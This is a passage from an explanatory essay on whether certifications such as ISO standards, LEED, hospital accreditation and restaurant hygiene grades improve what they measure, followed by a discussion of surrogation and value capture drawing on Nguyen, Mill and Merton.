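A certified organisation may perform better because good organisations seek the certificate (selection) or because seeking it made the organisation better (improvement). Suppose 2% of the products from certified factories are defective, compared with 4.5% from other factories. Before the first group got its certificates, the figures were 3% and 5%. Most of today's gap of 2.5 points was therefore there already. The certified factories improved by one point and the others by half a point, so certification can account for at most the other half point:

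(2 − 3) − (4.5 − 5) = −0.5

Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the certificate both groups would have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if, for example, a factory applies for certification just after hiring a better manager, who would have cut defects anyway.

A buyer choosing a supplier today can use the whole 2.5 points, whatever caused them, but a government deciding whether to subsidise certification should consider only the half point. Selection can also make certified organisations worse than average, as it did with TRUSTe's privacy seal, which attracted worse websites.

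### ISO 9001 and the firms that adopt it

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. Their method had three steps:

1. Using 143,580 yearly records of firms, they estimated each firm's chance of adopting ISO 9001 in a given year from its industry, region, size, sales, pay and injuries.
2. They paired each adopter with a firm that had a similar chance but didn't adopt. This gave 471 pairs.
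3. They compared how the two firms in each pair changed afterwards.

The adopters grew faster than the matched firms. The World Bank's *The Effects of Adopting International Standards on Firms’ Performance*, a review for its World Development Report 2025, reports that employment rose by about 10 percentage points more among adopters, total payroll by 17.7% more and average pay by 7.5% more. Adopters were also far less likely to go out of business. In one appendix model, Levine and Toffel estimated that adopters failed at about a twentieth of the rate of the firms they were paired with.

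An effect that large is hard to attribute to a management standard. A firm that expects to close next year won't start a long and costly certification, so the adopters probably included few firms that were about to fail. Levine and Toffel looked for signs of this in credit records and found none. On a scale of how promptly firms pay their bills, the lowest scores averaged 67.6 for adopters and 68.5 for the others. But credit records wouldn't show that an owner planned to retire and close the firm.

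Injury rates fell slightly at the firms that adopted certification, which would be better evidence of changed practice than sales. However, by one measure, these firms' injury costs had risen by about 25% in the years before certification, while those of the matched firms had fallen by 4%. Some of the later fall in injuries may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad period.

Even if certification caused the growth and survival, that wouldn't refute decoupling. Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations which adopt approved structures will attract resources and survive longer, whether or not the structures improve their work. A customer who buys only from certified suppliers can raise a decoupled firm's sales as much as those of other certified firms.

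The same problem affects much of the wider literature. The World Bank review covered 28 studies of ISO standards, organic and Fairtrade labels, and similar schemes. All 12 studies of sales found a positive effect, as did 13 of 16 on profits and seven of nine on productivity. None was a randomised trial, and the review found no experimental study that dealt convincingly with selection. It also warned of publication bias, which makes the unanimous result on sales weaker evidence than it appears. The review mostly covered benefits to firms and their workers, so it offers little evidence on whether customers got better products. Taylor (2025), in *Foundations and Fault Lines*, still thought that researchers know little about whether certifications truly benefit the firms that adopt them.

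*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) examined the family of standards that includes ISO 9001. According to the World Bank review, it found that returns on assets and sales improved, usually within two years of certification, and that the improvement lasted up to five years. The review also reports a 2008 study by Benner and Veloso in which early adopters gained more than later ones. Early adopters would gain more if the certificate helps most while few competitors have it. They would also gain more if the standard really improved factories, because firms earn no extra profit from an improvement once all their rivals have made it too.

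Some certificates do change practice, the opposite of decoupling, but the holder can end up worse off. According to the World Bank review, coffee farmers in Uganda with joint Fairtrade and organic certification had lower yields because of the changes they made to qualify, and the higher price didn't make up for the loss. The farmers' goal is income, while someone who buys organic coffee may care more about pesticides.

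### ISO 14001 and pollution

Pollution is a better test, because a factory's emissions are close to what the public wants a green certificate to reduce. ISO 14001 requires a firm to set environmental targets, write procedures for meeting them and submit to audits. Like ISO 9001, it doesn't require specific results.

In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared about 3,000 American industrial sites, some of them certified to ISO 14001. The certified sites cut their emissions more than the others, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for each site's past pollution, its record of obeying the law, and the fact that sites choose whether to join. The "weak sword" of the title is the audit, which ISO 14001 requires without making firms publish the results. On average, members didn't shirk, though Potoski and Prakash had reason to expect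 that many would.

An average improvement can hide plants that changed nothing, though. If half the certified plants cut emissions by 20% and the other half do nothing, the average cut is 10%. A study would correctly report that certified plants improved on average, even though half of them were decoupled. In a 2011 article in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared certified facilities by how well they had put ISO 14001 into practice. Those that had implemented it thoroughly had better environmental performance after certification than those that had done so superficially. Both groups held the same certificate, so buyers could not use it to tell them apart.

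This supports Meyer and Rowan fairly directly, but there may again be a selection effect, since managers who take a standard seriously may already have taken pollution seriously. The result shows that some plants adopt the standard only shallowly and that these plants perform worse, but it doesn't show how much they would improve if they were made to do what the standard requires.

### The energy that LEED buildings use

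LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is the US Green Building Council's certificate for buildings. A building earns points for features such as efficient heating, water-saving taps and a site near public transport, and the total determines whether it is rated certified, silver, gold or platinum. During the period covered by the studies below, new buildings earned their energy points mainly for the performance a computer model predicted from the design.

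Guy Newsham, Sandra Mancini and Benjamin Birt (2009) compared the measured energy use of 100 LEED buildings with that of similar buildings in a national survey. On average, the LEED buildings used 18% to 39% less energy per unit of floor area. But 28% to 35% of them used more than their conventional counterparts, and a building's measured energy use correlated only weakly with its LEED level or the number of energy points it had earned.

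John Scofield, a physicist, used the same data that year and concluded that the LEED offices had saved no significant amount of energy. One of his two main objections was that Newsham and colleagues had averaged the buildings' energy use per square metre, so a small, efficient building counted as much as a large, wasteful one. For example, if an office of 1,000 square metres uses 100 kilowatt-hours per square metre and one of 9,000 square metres uses 300, the average of the two rates is 200. Yet together they use 2.8 million kilowatt-hours on 10,000 square metres, which is 280 per square metre.

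His other objection was that energy measured at the building leaves out the energy lost in generating and delivering electricity. A building that replaces a gas boiler with electric heaters can look more efficient at the meter while causing power stations to burn more fuel. When Scofield weighted the offices by size, the LEED group and the comparison group were statistically indistinguishable, whether or not he counted those losses.

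Averaging the rates is a reasonable way to compare a typical LEED building with its neighbours, but Scofield's calculation is the right one for a city that wants to cut its total emissions. He later had better data, because New York began to publish the energy use of its large buildings. Among 953 offices there, the 21 with LEED certificates did no better as a group than the rest, although the gold-rated ones used about 20% less energy. With only 21 certified buildings, a few of them could account for much of the difference between levels.

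None of these comparisons followed buildings from before certification to after it, which is impossible for new buildings. They are therefore more useful to a tenant judging what to expect from a certified building than to a government judging what the label has achieved. For both purposes, the weak link between energy points and measured energy use is the strongest evidence against the label, because it doesn't depend on the choice of average.

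### Accredited hospitals and their patients

When Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals tried to ignore their cure rates, outsiders could do little to check those rates. Today researchers can follow patients through insurance records. Miranda Lam and colleagues (2018) did so for more than 4 million patients aged 65 or over at 4,400 American hospitals. A private body, usually the Joint Commission, had accredited about three quarters of the hospitals, and state inspectors reviewed the rest.

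| | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' own rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in medical deaths narrowly missed the significance level the researchers had set in advance. If it is real, it amounts to one death in every 250 patients, which would matter a great deal. The differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were significant, and the ratings favoured the state-inspected hospitals. Since both groups had inspectors, the study compares two kinds of inspection and doesn't show how hospitals would do without any.

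*Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) later compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by DNV, a rival accreditor. The Joint Commission hospitals had lower mortality from heart failure, but most measures showed no significant difference.

Other studies are more favourable to accreditation. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported a positive effect, five reported none, and no study found an overall negative one. The favourable results on mortality came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of those mortality studies compared hospitals that met most of the accreditor's standards with hospitals that met fewer, so they are stronger evidence that the detailed findings behind a certificate are informative than that the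 certificate itself is.

*Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) examined whether hospitals gave recommended treatments, but not how patients fared. Accredited hospitals were ahead in 2004 and had improved more by 2008, which suggests both that better hospitals tend to become accredited and that accreditation helps them improve. Four of the five researchers worked for the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found that heart attack patients at accredited hospitals were somewhat less likely to die within 30 days, even though they had arrived in worse condition. They were no less likely to be readmitted, and their stays were no shorter.

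*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) is one of the few studies that followed hospitals from before accreditation to after it. It found no significant general improvement. One kind of bloodstream infection became less common, but deaths in hospital rose after accreditation. The researchers could not explain the increase. They considered whether newly accredited hospitals had begun to attract sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks had also risen, and a heart attack is severe whichever hospital the patient goes to.

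The most direct evidence on decoupling comes from hospital inspections. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena (2017) compared death rates during and around the Joint Commission's unannounced visits to nearly 2,000 hospitals. Among patients admitted in the week of a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. In major teaching hospitals, the figures were 5.93% and 6.41%. Each hospital is compared with itself, so selection can't explain the difference.

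The overall difference is small, and its confidence interval nearly includes zero. But if staff do take more care while inspectors are present, inspection seems to save lives, which counts against the view that it is mere ceremony. The finding also fits decoupling, because the improvement ends when the inspectors leave.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years the best evidence that a simple mark can improve what it stands for came from the hygiene grades posted in Los Angeles restaurant windows. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera film of filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted to display hygiene inspection results, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card with a letter grade. By the end of the year most restaurants had to display the card.

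Jin and Leslie reported three effects in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Customers began to respond to hygiene, which had not affected a restaurant's revenue before, and an A now brought in about 5% more than a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The last finding mattered most because inspectors might have become more generous with their scores, while hospitals had no reason to favour restaurants.

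To estimate the effect on illness, Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, before and after the cards. They also used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which cleaner restaurants wouldn't prevent. If admissions for ulcers had fallen in Los Angeles as well, the cause would probably have been something about its hospitals. In outline:

effect of grades = (change in Los Angeles − change elsewhere, food-borne illness) − (change in Los Angeles − change elsewhere, other digestive disorders)

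The result became a model for disclosure policy. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after it was published. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates they could identify. The three researchers had also believed the result. But while planning a randomised trial of grades in Seattle, they found that admissions for food poisoning varied so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect, and they wondered how the Los Angeles study had detected one.

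They collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009, along with doctors' and laboratories' reports of illness, which are far more numerous. These revealed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state just before the grades came in. Its main source seems to have been a single large egg farm. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region, including in Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times:

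| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other southern counties as if those had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. They still found an "effect" of about 25%, the same as for Los Angeles.

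They also found a fault in the statistical model. It assumed that food-borne illness and other digestive disorders had followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. When they corrected this and used southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero. When they used all the rest of California instead, the corrected model still estimated a fall of about 18%. Adding campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, reduced this to about 10%, which was no longer statistically significant.

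In their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that the rate had fallen relative to the rest of the state, but agreed that the fall was insignificant relative to southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, which could happen if, for instance, restaurant chains raised their standards everywhere. But Orange County's rate fell by about 41% in 1998 and Los Angeles's by about 20%, and a spillover twice as large as the effect in Los Angeles itself is hard to believe. Ho and colleagues tested for spillovers and found no significant evidence of them.

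The 20% figure should no longer be used as evidence that grades prevent illness, but grades may still prevent it. The estimate of zero had a margin of error of about 20% in either direction, and Ho and colleagues noted in an earlier version that the improved designs could not detect even substantial effects. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. Restaurants probably did respond to the cards, but nobody knows whether fewer people fell ill as a result.

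### What the more informative marks have in common

Comparisons between fields are rough, since hospitals and office blocks differ in many ways besides their certificates. But the cases suggest that how well a certificate indicates performance depends on what the certifier tests. An assayer tests the silver in a spoon, so the hallmark is good evidence of its silver content. LEED tested designs, and its points were a poor guide to energy bills. ISO 14001 auditors test a management system, and a plant can hold the certificate whether or not it uses the system.

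Results are sometimes a poor test of certification. *The Triviality of Measuring Ultimate Outcomes* (2014) argues that researchers who evaluate farm certification should concentrate on whether farmers have learned and adopted good practices, because income and poverty depend on much that a certifier can't influence. Results are also unreliable when numbers are small. If a hospital treats 100 heart-attack patients a year and 10% usually die, chance alone will often move the figure to 7% or 13%, so one year's deaths are a poor basis for withdrawing a certificate. Checking whether staff give the right drugs is more reliable, provided that the drugs are known to work, but many management procedures have not been shown to work.

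The frequency and predictability of checks matter too. A new building's LEED certificate describes the building around the time it opened and doesn't reflect how tenants later heat and cool it. In Los Angeles, inspectors visited each restaurant about twice a year at random times. The hospital study suggests that when visits happen only once every few years, even unannounced ones may change care mainly while the inspectors are there.

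Certified organisations have more reason to maintain standards between inspections when customers can see the results. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, and by a further 9% when Yelp showed a warning on the worst. Restaurants that got a warning were then less likely to get a second one. In 2006, Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor found that ISO-certified firms in China put the standard into practice more thoroughly when their customers monitored them and seemed likely to punish lapses. American hospitals face less of this pressure from accreditation. In 2017 the agency that runs Medicare proposed to make accreditors publish their inspection reports, but then withdrew the plan.

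Visibility has little effect on organisations that never apply for certification. Participants in a workshop described in the National Research Council's *Certifiably Sustainable?* (2010) observed that voluntary sustainability schemes had concentrated on the best producers and had not been good at raising standards among the worst. Such a scheme can have an accurate mark, well-informed customers and certified farms that are better than the rest, while the farms that do most of the damage carry on uncertified.

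## Taking the measure for the goal: surrogation and value capture

Anna runs a furniture factory and doesn't want anyone to get hurt there. Her biggest customer buys only from factories with a safety certificate. The auditor mainly reads the safety manual and the training records, so every spring Anna spends a week putting both in order. She might do this with any of three attitudes to the certificate.

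She may only want the reward. She knows that the auditor never watches anyone use a saw, and she checks whether the factory is safe by walking round it. If her customer stopped asking for the certificate, she would stop renewing it.

She may have forgotten that the certificate is only a measure of safety. Researchers call this surrogation. She still wants nobody to get hurt, but once the certificate arrives she believes the factory is safe and stops walking round it. If someone showed her that certified factories had as many accidents as uncertified ones, she would worry and go to look at the saws.

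Or she may have come to value the certificate itself, which is value capture. She could explain that it doesn't measure injuries, but she now considers a year good if the audit finds no faults. Neither losing the customer nor the accident figures would change that.

| Anna's attitude | What she wants | What would change her behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing the reward | The contract, and a safe factory | The customer no longer asks for the certificate |
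| Surrogation | A safe factory | Evidence that certified factories aren't safer |
| Value capture | The certificate | A change in what she cares about |

The week of paperwork looks the same in all three cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart by watching. One case can also follow another. The Inexact Sciences' essay *Surrogation*, which uses the word for all of this, distinguishes changing one's behaviour to suit a measure from internalising it, and suggests that these may be stages.

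Mixing them up can lead to the wrong diagnosis. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked how many products it sold to each. Employees then opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler (2019) blamed surrogation by the bank's management, which may be right. But an employee who opened a secret account was probably chasing a sales target, and can hardly have mistaken the account for a long-term relationship.

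### Answering an easier question

The term "surrogation" comes from accounting research. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, applied it to managers who act as though a measure were the thing it represents. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers runs a survey, and its managers come to treat the score as satisfaction.

Choi and colleagues explained this by attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, since with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Those who get it wrong seem to have split $1.10 into $1 and 10 cents, which is easier than solving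 the problem.

This kind of substitution requires three conditions: the answer people want is hard to reach, another answer comes easily to mind, and they fail to reject it. "Is the factory safe?" is a hard question for Anna, but she can answer "Did we pass?" by looking at the certificate on the wall. The parallel isn't exact, as The Inexact Sciences points out, because attribute substitution is quick and unconscious, while Anna has had years to notice her mistake.

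Choi and colleagues predicted that managers would be most likely to surrogate when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less likely when it depended on several measures of that goal. Two experiments supported this prediction. A plausible reason is that the measures sometimes conflict. If scores on a customer satisfaction survey rise while fewer customers come back, a manager has to think about what customer satisfaction means.

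People still favoured the measure when the researchers stopped paying them for it, and even when favouring it meant giving up money. That is hard to explain if they only wanted the money. It fits the second Anna, who would go on trusting the certificate after the customer had left.

### Later tests of surrogation

Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine managing a city's water-treatment plant and to choose one of nine cheaper ways to treat the water. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range but might lower its quality, and the instructions warned that poorer water could seriously affect people who were very old, very young or ill.

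Half the participants received a fixed payment of 100,000 "lira", worth $5. The others received 20% of whatever their choice saved the plant. Half of each group read that the city council was rigid and wanted the largest possible saving whatever the consultant warned. The rest read that it was flexible and took warnings into account. On a scale from 1 to 9, where a higher number meant more surrogation, the average choices were:

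| | Rigid council | Flexible council |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 4.85 | 4.26 |
| Share of the savings | 7.20 | 6.76 |

Performance pay raised the average by about 2.4 points, or roughly one standard deviation. But it paid people directly for choosing a larger saving, so a participant who knew that low cost didn't mean good water could have chosen the same option for the money. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pay changes choices, but weak evidence that it changes what people believe a measure is.

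Akinyele had also predicted more surrogation under the rigid council, but this prediction failed. The difference was about half a point and could easily have been due to chance. With only 40 people under each council, though, the experiment could have missed an effect half as large as the effect of pay.

Other researchers have found surrogation even when no pay was involved. *Surrogation*, a seminar paper on measurement and cognitive effort, reports that the presence of a measure was enough to produce it, and that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. In a brain-imaging study, thinking about measures produced brain activity similar to thinking about concrete words, while thinking about strategies produced activity similar to thinking about abstract ones. That fits the idea that measures are easier to hold in mind, but it doesn't show that people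 confuse measures with strategies.

People seem less likely to mistake a measure for the goal when they have helped decide what the measure is for. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers who helped select a strategy surrogated less. Joining the discussion but not the choice didn't have the same effect. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested measurement systems with some flexibility in decisions about new products. Flexibility reduced surrogation when business conditions were changing quickly and when investing in one thing meant giving up another.

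Jeremiah Bentley (2019) studied how chasing rewards may turn into surrogation. A technician whose bonus depends on the number of tickets closed per shift may hurry through difficult repairs. Someone who believes in doing good work will find this uncomfortable, and can relieve the discomfort by deciding that closing tickets *is* good work. In Bentley's experiments, people who were given the chance to explain their decisions in writing distorted their work less. They also surrogated less, meaning they were less likely to believe that the measure was "reality" (Strategic Finance, *let me explain!*). The effect was larger among people who strongly preferred to be consistent, as we would expect if discomfort is the cause.

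Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 executives and middle managers and found that executives deliberately designed performance dashboards to get their staff to surrogate, or treat the measures as the strategy. If the measures are good, a warehouse supervisor who surrogates may do the job well. The executives still have to remember the difference between the measures and the strategy, since somebody must notice when the measures need to change.

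### What value capture is

A person can know that a measure isn't the goal and still live by the measure. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives the example of John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday with a friend. They wouldn't go to the opera with her because that meant too few steps on their Fitbits, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just much clearer than anything else they cared about.

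Value capture, on this account, has three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, usually one that is simpler, standardised or numerical.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

The Inexact Sciences quotes an earlier version of the definition, which had another step, "Our lives get worse." The 2024 version leaves this out, so value capture is no longer harmful by definition. Nguyen thinks that it may sometimes be worthwhile despite its drawbacks.

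Using a measure is not in itself value capture. Someone who wants to feel fitter can aim for a daily step count for a few months and then ask whether their body works better and whether they are happier. If not, they change the target or drop it. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy, because the person still judges the target by the richer value. People only need to review the target from time to time and act on the answer. Many seem to start this way but drift into value capture. Nguyen has heard from a number of people who started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that goal.

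### Letting the certificate decide

Value capture can be "wholesale", as when someone enters a career for the joy of it and ends up caring only about the money. Such people now describe their values differently. In "application capture", people describe their values as they always have, but use the measure to judge whether they have lived up to them. Nguyen's example is an academic who would always say that truth and understanding matter most, but who judges an article's success by its citations and the rank of the journal. The academic's next article then resembles the ones that scored well.

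The Anna who dreams of a faultless audit is a wholesale case. Suppose instead that she still says, sincerely, that nobody should get hurt. When she decides whether the factory needs new saw guards, she asks whether it would pass the audit without them, and if it would, she spends the money elsewhere. This is close to surrogation, and the two must often occur together in practice. But she needn't hold any false belief. If a friend asked whether a certified factory could be dangerous, she would say yes.

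Application capture is particularly likely with certificates. A safe factory could always be safer, so Anna never finishes working toward the goal, whereas she can pass the certification on a specific date. The certificate also has "safety" in its name, so she can use the same word for what she values and what she checks. An academic who counts citations has to switch from talking about truth to talking about numbers, and may notice the change.

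A certificate is also easy to defend. If an insurer or the board asks Anna whether the factory is safe, she can produce a document that someone else has signed. A Fitbit may show a record number of steps on a day when its owner's knees hurt, which gives the owner some reason to question the measure. Anna's certificate gives her no such reason, because it stays the same from day to day, even after an accident.

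Buyers can be captured in the same way. A shopper may care a great deal about how farmers treat their hens and, for years, choose eggs by looking for one label. This is sensible if the label is reliable and the shopper would stop buying the eggs on learning that it wasn't. It becomes application capture if the shopper now treats "Are the hens well treated?" and "Is the label on the box?" as the same question.

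### The law-school rankings

Nguyen's main case is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. It comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings existed, applicants read about schools, visited them and talked to people. The schools had different aims, such as legal research, corporate work or serving a poor community nearby, so choosing between them made applicants think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be.

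The rankings replaced much of this with a single list. The formula gave the most weight to new students' grades and admission-test scores and to how many graduates found jobs. A school that focused on something else, such as local students with weaker scores, fell down the list and lost applicants and donations. Espeland and Sauder reported that most schools had given up their distinctive missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula.

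Nguyen treats the schools and the students differently. A dean who hates the rankings may still have to pursue a higher rank to keep the school open, without any change in values. In 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard stopped supplying data to the magazine, which suggests at least some schools had gone along with the rankings without believing in them, though leaving was less risky for these two than for most. Many applicants, by contrast, seemed to care about the rankings directly. They assumed they should go to the "best" school that would take them, and that the rankings determined which one was best.

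Students have incentives too, because employers look at the rankings. Nguyen accepts that this explains some of their behaviour. A student who wants to work on immigration reform might reasonably use the rankings to find influential schools, then choose a lower-ranked one with better training in that work. Espeland and Sauder's evidence came partly from online discussions between applicants, and people who join those discussions may care more about rank than other applicants do. To separate capture from incentives, a researcher could ask applicants to choose between two schools with the same job prospects but different ranks.

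Incentives were weaker in the case of the Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index issued it with a long report that called the ranking a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to rise in the ranking, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. They may still have wanted the prestige.

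### Nguyen's argument against it

One might reply that law schools and countries just need better measures. Nguyen thinks that no institutional measure is likely to make a good personal value, even if it does its own job perfectly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and small groups live better when their values fit their own character and circumstances.
2. They find values that fit by trying them, noticing how life goes and adjusting them.
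3. Large institutions need measures that different people can apply in the same way in different places, and that administrators can compare and add up.
4. Such measures have to leave out whatever only local people can judge, and an individual can't alter them.
5. Someone who adopts such a measure unadjusted gives up the adjusting described in step 2.
6. Their values will therefore probably fit them less well.

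The first two steps draw on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argued that people can learn from boredom and interest how well their aims suit them. Nguyen's own example is rock climbing, where most beginners try to move up a standard scale of difficulty. Nguyen was miserable and full of dread when pursuing that goal. The trips became restful and happy when the goal was instead to find elegant climbs and do them delicately.

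Steps 3 and 4 rest on histories of measurement, especially Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995). People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was as much land as an average family needed, so it was small in a fertile valley and large on poor soil. A king who gave each soldier one hide treated them fairly, but only someone who knew the district could say how big a hide was there. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant clerk can add up acres without knowing anything about the soil, but the total leaves out what mattered most to a family, which was whether the land could support them.

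Grades also give up detail so that they can be compared easily. A teacher can write different comments on the same kind of essay for a future nurse and a future journalist. An admissions officer can't sort thousands of applications by those comments, but can sort them by grade average in seconds. Relying on such measures doesn't require bad intentions, since a charity that works in many places needs figures that can be compared across them as much as a corporation does.

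The same features attract people to these measures. Familiar, clear information feels truer, whether or not it is. A number is also easier to explain to strangers than why one loves a particular piece of music. And a clear target spares people from weighing the things they care about against each other.

The argument depends heavily on step 1, for which Nguyen offers a theory and a personal story more than data. Some experiments offer support. Jordan Etkin (2016) found that showing people a count of their steps made them walk more but enjoy it less, though they hadn't necessarily adopted the count as a value. Step 1 is also more convincing for hobbies than for duties to other people. A nurse who finds hand-washing tedious shouldn't conclude that hygiene is a poor fit. Nguyen allows for such cases by proposing "value federalism", in which people share standard targets for things like vaccination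 and climate change but decide for themselves about matters such as fitness and family life.

Scale can strip detail from targets even when people set their own. In a lightly fictionalised example, Nguyen helped to organise a university's humanities departments against budget cuts. The departments agreed to ask for 5% more posts and greater racial diversity among staff. Nguyen would also have liked to ask for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but nobody could track those across departments over several years. Nguyen calls this danger "value swamping", and it could also affect a profession that writes its own certification standard.

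*The Score* (2026), Nguyen's book for general readers, gives more attention to games. A game's points are at least as crude as any institutional measure, and someone else invented them, yet chasing them for an evening can be delightful. Players adopt a goal, enjoy the struggle and drop the goal when the game ends. This makes it harder to blame the harm done by measures on their simplicity alone. A crude score seems to do most damage when people can't easily set it aside, for example because it will affect their next job application.

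### Consent and outside influence

Many people want a measure to control their behavior. They buy a Fitbit or use Duolingo, an app that awards points for language practice, because they know they won't exercise or study otherwise. If the measure helps them do what they had already decided to do, they seem to have gained control over their lives.

Nguyen agrees that capture can be voluntary but doesn't think consent removes the harm. Someone who clicks "accept" on a software licence agrees to all of it without any say in the terms. Similarly, the owner of a Fitbit can use or ignore its step count but can't change it to include a calm hour in a canoe. Nguyen once tried to show that capture violates autonomy but gave up that argument, partly because people acquire so many of their values from others. Nguyen now argues only that values acquired through capture tend to fit people badly.

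For some people that trade may be worthwhile. Someone who would otherwise sit on the sofa is better off counting steps, even if that value fits them badly, than holding a subtler value that never gets them outdoors. But this objection best supports controlled use of a target, since a person who reviews it every few months can have most of the benefit without being captured.

Another objection is that all values come from somewhere. Children learn them from parents, and adults from friends, teachers and religions. Nguyen learned to love jazz from a friend and sees nothing wrong with that, because the love changed as Nguyen listened to more music. On this view, it doesn't matter that a value came from outside if the person who learned it goes on to adapt it.

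This answer leaves a problem. Nguyen says some climbers flourish by working their way up the difficulty scale. Suppose one of them tries other ways of climbing, finds them dull and returns to the scale. She has adopted an outside standard without changing it, and it dominates her climbing, so she seems to meet the definition of value capture even though she has done all the testing Nguyen recommends. It would be better to ask whether she would still give up the standard if it stopped suiting her than whether she has altered it.

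### Mill on money and virtue

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill described how means become ends, and he didn't think this was always a mistake. He held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. He acknowledged that some people desire virtue for itself, but argued that virtue had become part of their happiness.

Mill used money to show how a means can become an end. Money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it will buy. But they associate it with so many pleasures that they begin to want to have it, often more than they want to spend it. Power and fame can become ends in the same way. Mill thought that people first value virtue because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and then come to love it for its own sake.

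In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore ridiculed Mill's claim that money can become part of a person's happiness, asking whether Mill thought that actual coins were part of a person's pleasant feelings. A defender of Mill can answer that having the money, rather than the metal itself, makes the miser happy. But Moore's complaint has some force against Mill's larger theory that people desire only happiness as an end, since a miser who wants money as an end seems to want something other than happiness.

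Mill's description of the miser doesn't depend on that theory, and it raises a problem for the view that valuing a means for itself is always an error. Mill judged these acquired desires by their effects. He approved of the love of money, power and fame up to the point where it did more harm than good to the general happiness. He wanted people to cultivate the love of virtue as strongly as possible, because this love makes them a blessing to others.

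By that standard, a silversmith who comes to love honest work for itself has changed for the better. He will go on using good silver when nobody is testing it. A silversmith who comes to love a row of clear hallmarks will be just as reliable while the assay is strict, but he may be content to solder marks from an old dish into a new pot. Both have turned a means into an end, but the love of honest work is safer because it is hard to satisfy without serving the customer.

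Virtue also differs from the measures that worry Nguyen because people have to work out what it requires, which they don't have to do with a grade of 68. An honest person, for example, must decide what honesty requires when a friend asks for an opinion of a bad novel, and their understanding of honesty can improve.

### How organisations lose the purpose

The sociologist Robert Merton described the same change inside organisations. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), he argued that a bureaucracy works well only if its staff follow rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and rewards them for it. The staff then become attached to the rules and apply them even in cases the rule-makers did not foresee. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

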